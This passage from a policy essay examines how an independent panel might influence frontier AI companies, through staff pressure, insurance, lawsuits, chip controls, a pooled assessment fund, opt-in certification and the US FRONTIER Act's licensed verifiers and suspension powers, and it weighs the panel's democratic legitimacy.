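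Another of those steps may matter more. Anthropic will try waiting 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to help develop later ones. Lifland's group estimates that doing this throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Amodei wants a law that initially sets the waiting period at 60 to 90 days. By the same forecast, that would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. All these estimated delays are medians of very wide ranges.

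The people who could have started the run chose to delay it, and they will judge in January whether the security is good enough. METR's November report on the speed of Anthropic's progress may have influenced them, but Amodei says they delayed because the company wanted a higher standard than it had. No written promise required the six-week delay, and no evaluator can hold him to the date.

### Staff, data, money, lawsuits and chips

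A panel that cannot give orders might still get help from people the company needs, starting with its staff. About a tenth of Anthropic's employees, and much smaller shares at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, signed the July 2026 letter on pacing AI development. When OpenAI's staff overpowered their board in 2023, more than 90% had threatened to leave, which would have hurt the company within days. The July signatories risked much less. A small group could still cause trouble if it included the few people who know how to plan the largest runs, but nobody has organised such a group.

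Amodei describes a gentler way for staff to influence companies. Many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few do, those companies nearly always become more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this but suspects that some candidates name a practice to show that they would fit in, which misleads rivals about how much it matters. A panel could help recruits by publishing which companies admit evaluators. This might persuade a company to admit some, but a few lost recruits seem unlikely to persuade one to cancel its next model.

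Restricting access to data works slowly. Publishers can refuse licences, and Cloudflare can block crawlers on the websites it protects, but a company about to start a training run has already collected the data it needs.

Investors could attach conditions to their money, though none is known to have done so because of the AI Safety Index's grades. Insurers have a better record with earlier technologies. After a steam boiler explosion killed one person at a German brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. It grew into the TÜV inspection bodies that now check German cars. Koivula and Tlaie (2025) tell this story in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* because they hope insurers will one day charge less to AI companies that independent assessors have examined.

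Insurance seems some way from giving an independent body power over frontier AI companies. Freedman and Hadfield say that insurers have no trusted outside source for judging catastrophic AI risk. Koivula and Tlaie add that an AI disaster could be global, whereas a boiler accident damages one brewery. An insurer can survive a claim for a brewery. AI companies can also go without insurance, because no US law requires them to insure a training run.

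The panel's budget would be tiny compared with the company's. Koivula and Tlaie put the capital spending of the leading AI companies in 2025 at between $19 billion and $100 billion each. The $71 million in commitments that METR raised over six months is about 0.4% of the lower figure. Accenture, which has a large commercial relationship with Anthropic, plans to invest an average of at least $200 million a year in embedded evaluation and similar work, so it will have far more to spend than METR, which takes no payment.

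A lawsuit works best after something has gone wrong. To sue in a US federal court, the panel would have to show that the run had injured it or was about to, and a forecast of danger to everybody would probably not be enough. If the model later caused harm, the victims' lawyers could use the panel's report to argue that the company had ignored a clear warning and so failed to take reasonable care. Amodei says that obeying an AI safety law should not protect a company from being sued. Mowshowitz agrees, but doubts that liability can do the job alone. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries, but it did not have to withdraw any model.

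Control over computing power is the strongest means of influencing a frontier developer, and the panel has none. A supplier could stop a training run before it began by refusing to provide chips, but suppliers make their money by selling them. Governments can overrule suppliers. American export controls already limit the chips that Chinese developers can buy, and Amodei is asking Congress for three more bills on chip controls. Restricting chips is also the measure most likely to affect the open-weight developer abroad, who can ignore American lawsuits, job candidates and newspapers.

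Lifland's group would instead cap how much computing power companies may spend on AI research. The group prefers a cap to Amodei's idea of blocking models that reach dangerous capabilities without matching improvements in safety, partly because it does not require anyone to agree on how dangerous a model is. A government would have to impose the cap or at least approve it, since competition law makes it risky for rivals to agree on one themselves.

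### Who chose these people?

Amodei came to AI from biology and expects it to speed up the search for cures. If he is right and the panel somehow got the power to stop the run, using that power could harm patients who have never heard of the panel. They could fairly ask who chose its members and who can remove them. The panel chose itself, and nobody can remove its members unless its donors withdraw their support.

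Expertise does not answer this objection, because whoever decides to stop a run must judge how much risk to the whole public is worth taking for benefits that some people will get sooner than others. Scientists may be better than most at estimating the risk, but they have no special claim to decide how much is acceptable. Critics of Asilomar made the same complaint about the biologists.

The panel could reply that its openness makes up for its members not being elected. It would publish its evidence, its reasoning and its members' financial interests, so that other experts could find its mistakes. If it was often wrong, people would stop listening, just as mail providers could stop using Spamhaus. It could add that nobody elected the heads of AI companies either, and they are making the same decision with more money at stake. Lifland uses a similar argument to defend giving government the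 power to block models, saying that officials would make many contested judgement calls, but that this is better than trusting companies to weigh the public's interest against their own.

The comparison with chief executives is fair. The argument from openness is weaker for AI than for most subjects, because the evidence consists of company secrets, as Anthropic's cuts to METR's report showed. A panel that stopped a training run on evidence it could not publish would have to ask the public to trust it. Trust may be enough for a body that only gives warnings, since anyone who doubts a warning can disregard it, but a body that can halt a company's work needs to answer to someone the public can vote out.

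### Borrowing power from governments

Several schemes keep independent experts but connect them to governments or to the industry's money.

| Scheme | Who picks the experts | What can follow a bad finding |
|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | UN member states appoint them | Governments discuss it |
| Pooled fund for evaluators | A non-profit that runs the fund | Bad publicity |
| Opt-in certification | The company, from bodies a government has authorised | The company loses protection from some lawsuits |
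| FRONTIER Act | The company, from verifiers the government has licensed | The US commerce secretary can suspend work on the model |

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which first met in March 2026, has 40 experts and produces annual reports on existing research. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, who had represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, describes how countries settled the panel's design. The developing countries wanted governments to have some say in guiding it, but richer countries strongly opposed this. Nearly everyone wanted to keep big technology companies from influencing the panel, yet four of its members work mainly for American ones.

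Oweke thinks such a panel needs some government involvement, because governments ignore scientists who are completely cut off from them, but that too much damages its scientific credibility. Governments approve the summaries of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's reports, and each cycle takes six or seven years. The AI panel is faster and freer from government control. But it can't inspect a company, and its reports summarise existing research, so it would be no use against a training run starting next month.

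Koivula and Tlaie propose a fund to stop companies from choosing and paying their own assessors. Each leading company would contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million. An independent non-profit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society, and would move assessors to another company after a set period. One large contribution would equal most of what METR raised in six months.

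The industry would still provide the money, and companies could refuse to pay, as the American accountants' institute did when its oversight board planned a special review. The fund also would not give assessors a right to enter a company, though a company that had paid into it for years might find it awkward to turn them away.

Ball's scheme would give companies a reason to accept outside scrutiny. A government would authorise private bodies to certify AI developers that chose to take part. A developer that met its certifier's standards would be protected from tort lawsuits over harm caused by customers misusing its models. Ball wants several certifiers to compete, because nobody yet knows which approach works best and a central government regulator would probably adapt too slowly.

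Competing certifiers need clients, and the easiest way to win them is to be lenient. Timber companies that find the Forest Stewardship Council too strict can go to PEFC instead. Ball includes safeguards against this, but a larger drawback is that people harmed by misuse would lose some of their right to sue. Amodei's position on liability rules out such a bargain. A company that badly wanted to start a forbidden run could also leave the scheme and risk being sued.

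The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, goes furthest. It would make the largest developers hire a licensed "independent verification organization". The requirement would cover companies with revenue above $5 billion that have spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years, according to Rep. Lori Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The bill's text, in Rep. Lori Trahan's office's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), would give verifiers access to unredacted records, staff and systems. Verifiers would report at least every six months to the company and a new Commerce Department official at the same time, so the company could not soften a report before the government saw it. They would also have to describe any limits on what they could see. A company that kept a verifier out could owe up to $1 million a day for each violation.

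If the panel in the example became a licensed verifier, the company that had refused it could no longer keep every verifier out. But the panel still could not stop a run itself. If it found an "imminent catastrophic risk", it would have 72 hours to tell the commerce secretary, who could suspend the model's development or use. A provisional order lasts 45 days and a final one 90, and the secretary needs new findings to renew it. The company can demand a quick hearing where the secretary must justify the order.

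The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, in one incident. The risk counts as imminent only if it is present or impending. That would be difficult to prove about a model that nobody has trained yet, so the bill is better suited to halting a training run that is going badly than to preventing a run from starting.

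Breaking an order could cost up to $10 million a day for each violation. A company that ignored a 90-day order throughout would owe at most $900 million for a single violation, less than 5% of the lowest capital spending figure that Koivula and Tlaie give. A company might pay that to stay ahead. Its executives would probably worry more that the bill also makes wilful violations a crime.

The verifiers would give up some independence in return for this. They would need a licence, which the government could revoke, and the companies they judged would hire them. According to PolicyRisk's *HR9925*, applicants would have to show that they were independent of the AI industry. The head of Congress's audit office would report every year on whether verifiers stayed independent. Fathom, a group that campaigns for this kind of licensing, thinks the threat of losing a licence will keep competing verifiers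 honest. Freedman runs Fathom, and Ball was a fellow there when he published his scheme, so much of the published case for private verifiers comes from people close to one organisation.

The bill would also make the secretary the only federal official who could restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk, so a panel that failed to convince the secretary would have no other federal official to turn to. States could not impose new duties on AI developers in the areas the bill covers, such as audits and incident reports. Amodei wants any federal law to set mainly minimum requirements that states can add to, and Mowshowitz would allow only the narrowest limits on states.

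The bill would probably miss many open-weight developers in other countries. Its definition of a developer includes foreign firms that do business in the United States, but a laboratory that gives its models away may never earn $5 billion. The United States would also have trouble collecting a fine from a company with no American assets.

Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026, and the House sent it to two committees (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). In August one of its sponsors, Suhas Subramanyam, pressed for a committee vote in September and for new language on keeping models contained (Kelley, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). At the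 end of November Amodei was still offering an "early outline" of what a federal law might contain.
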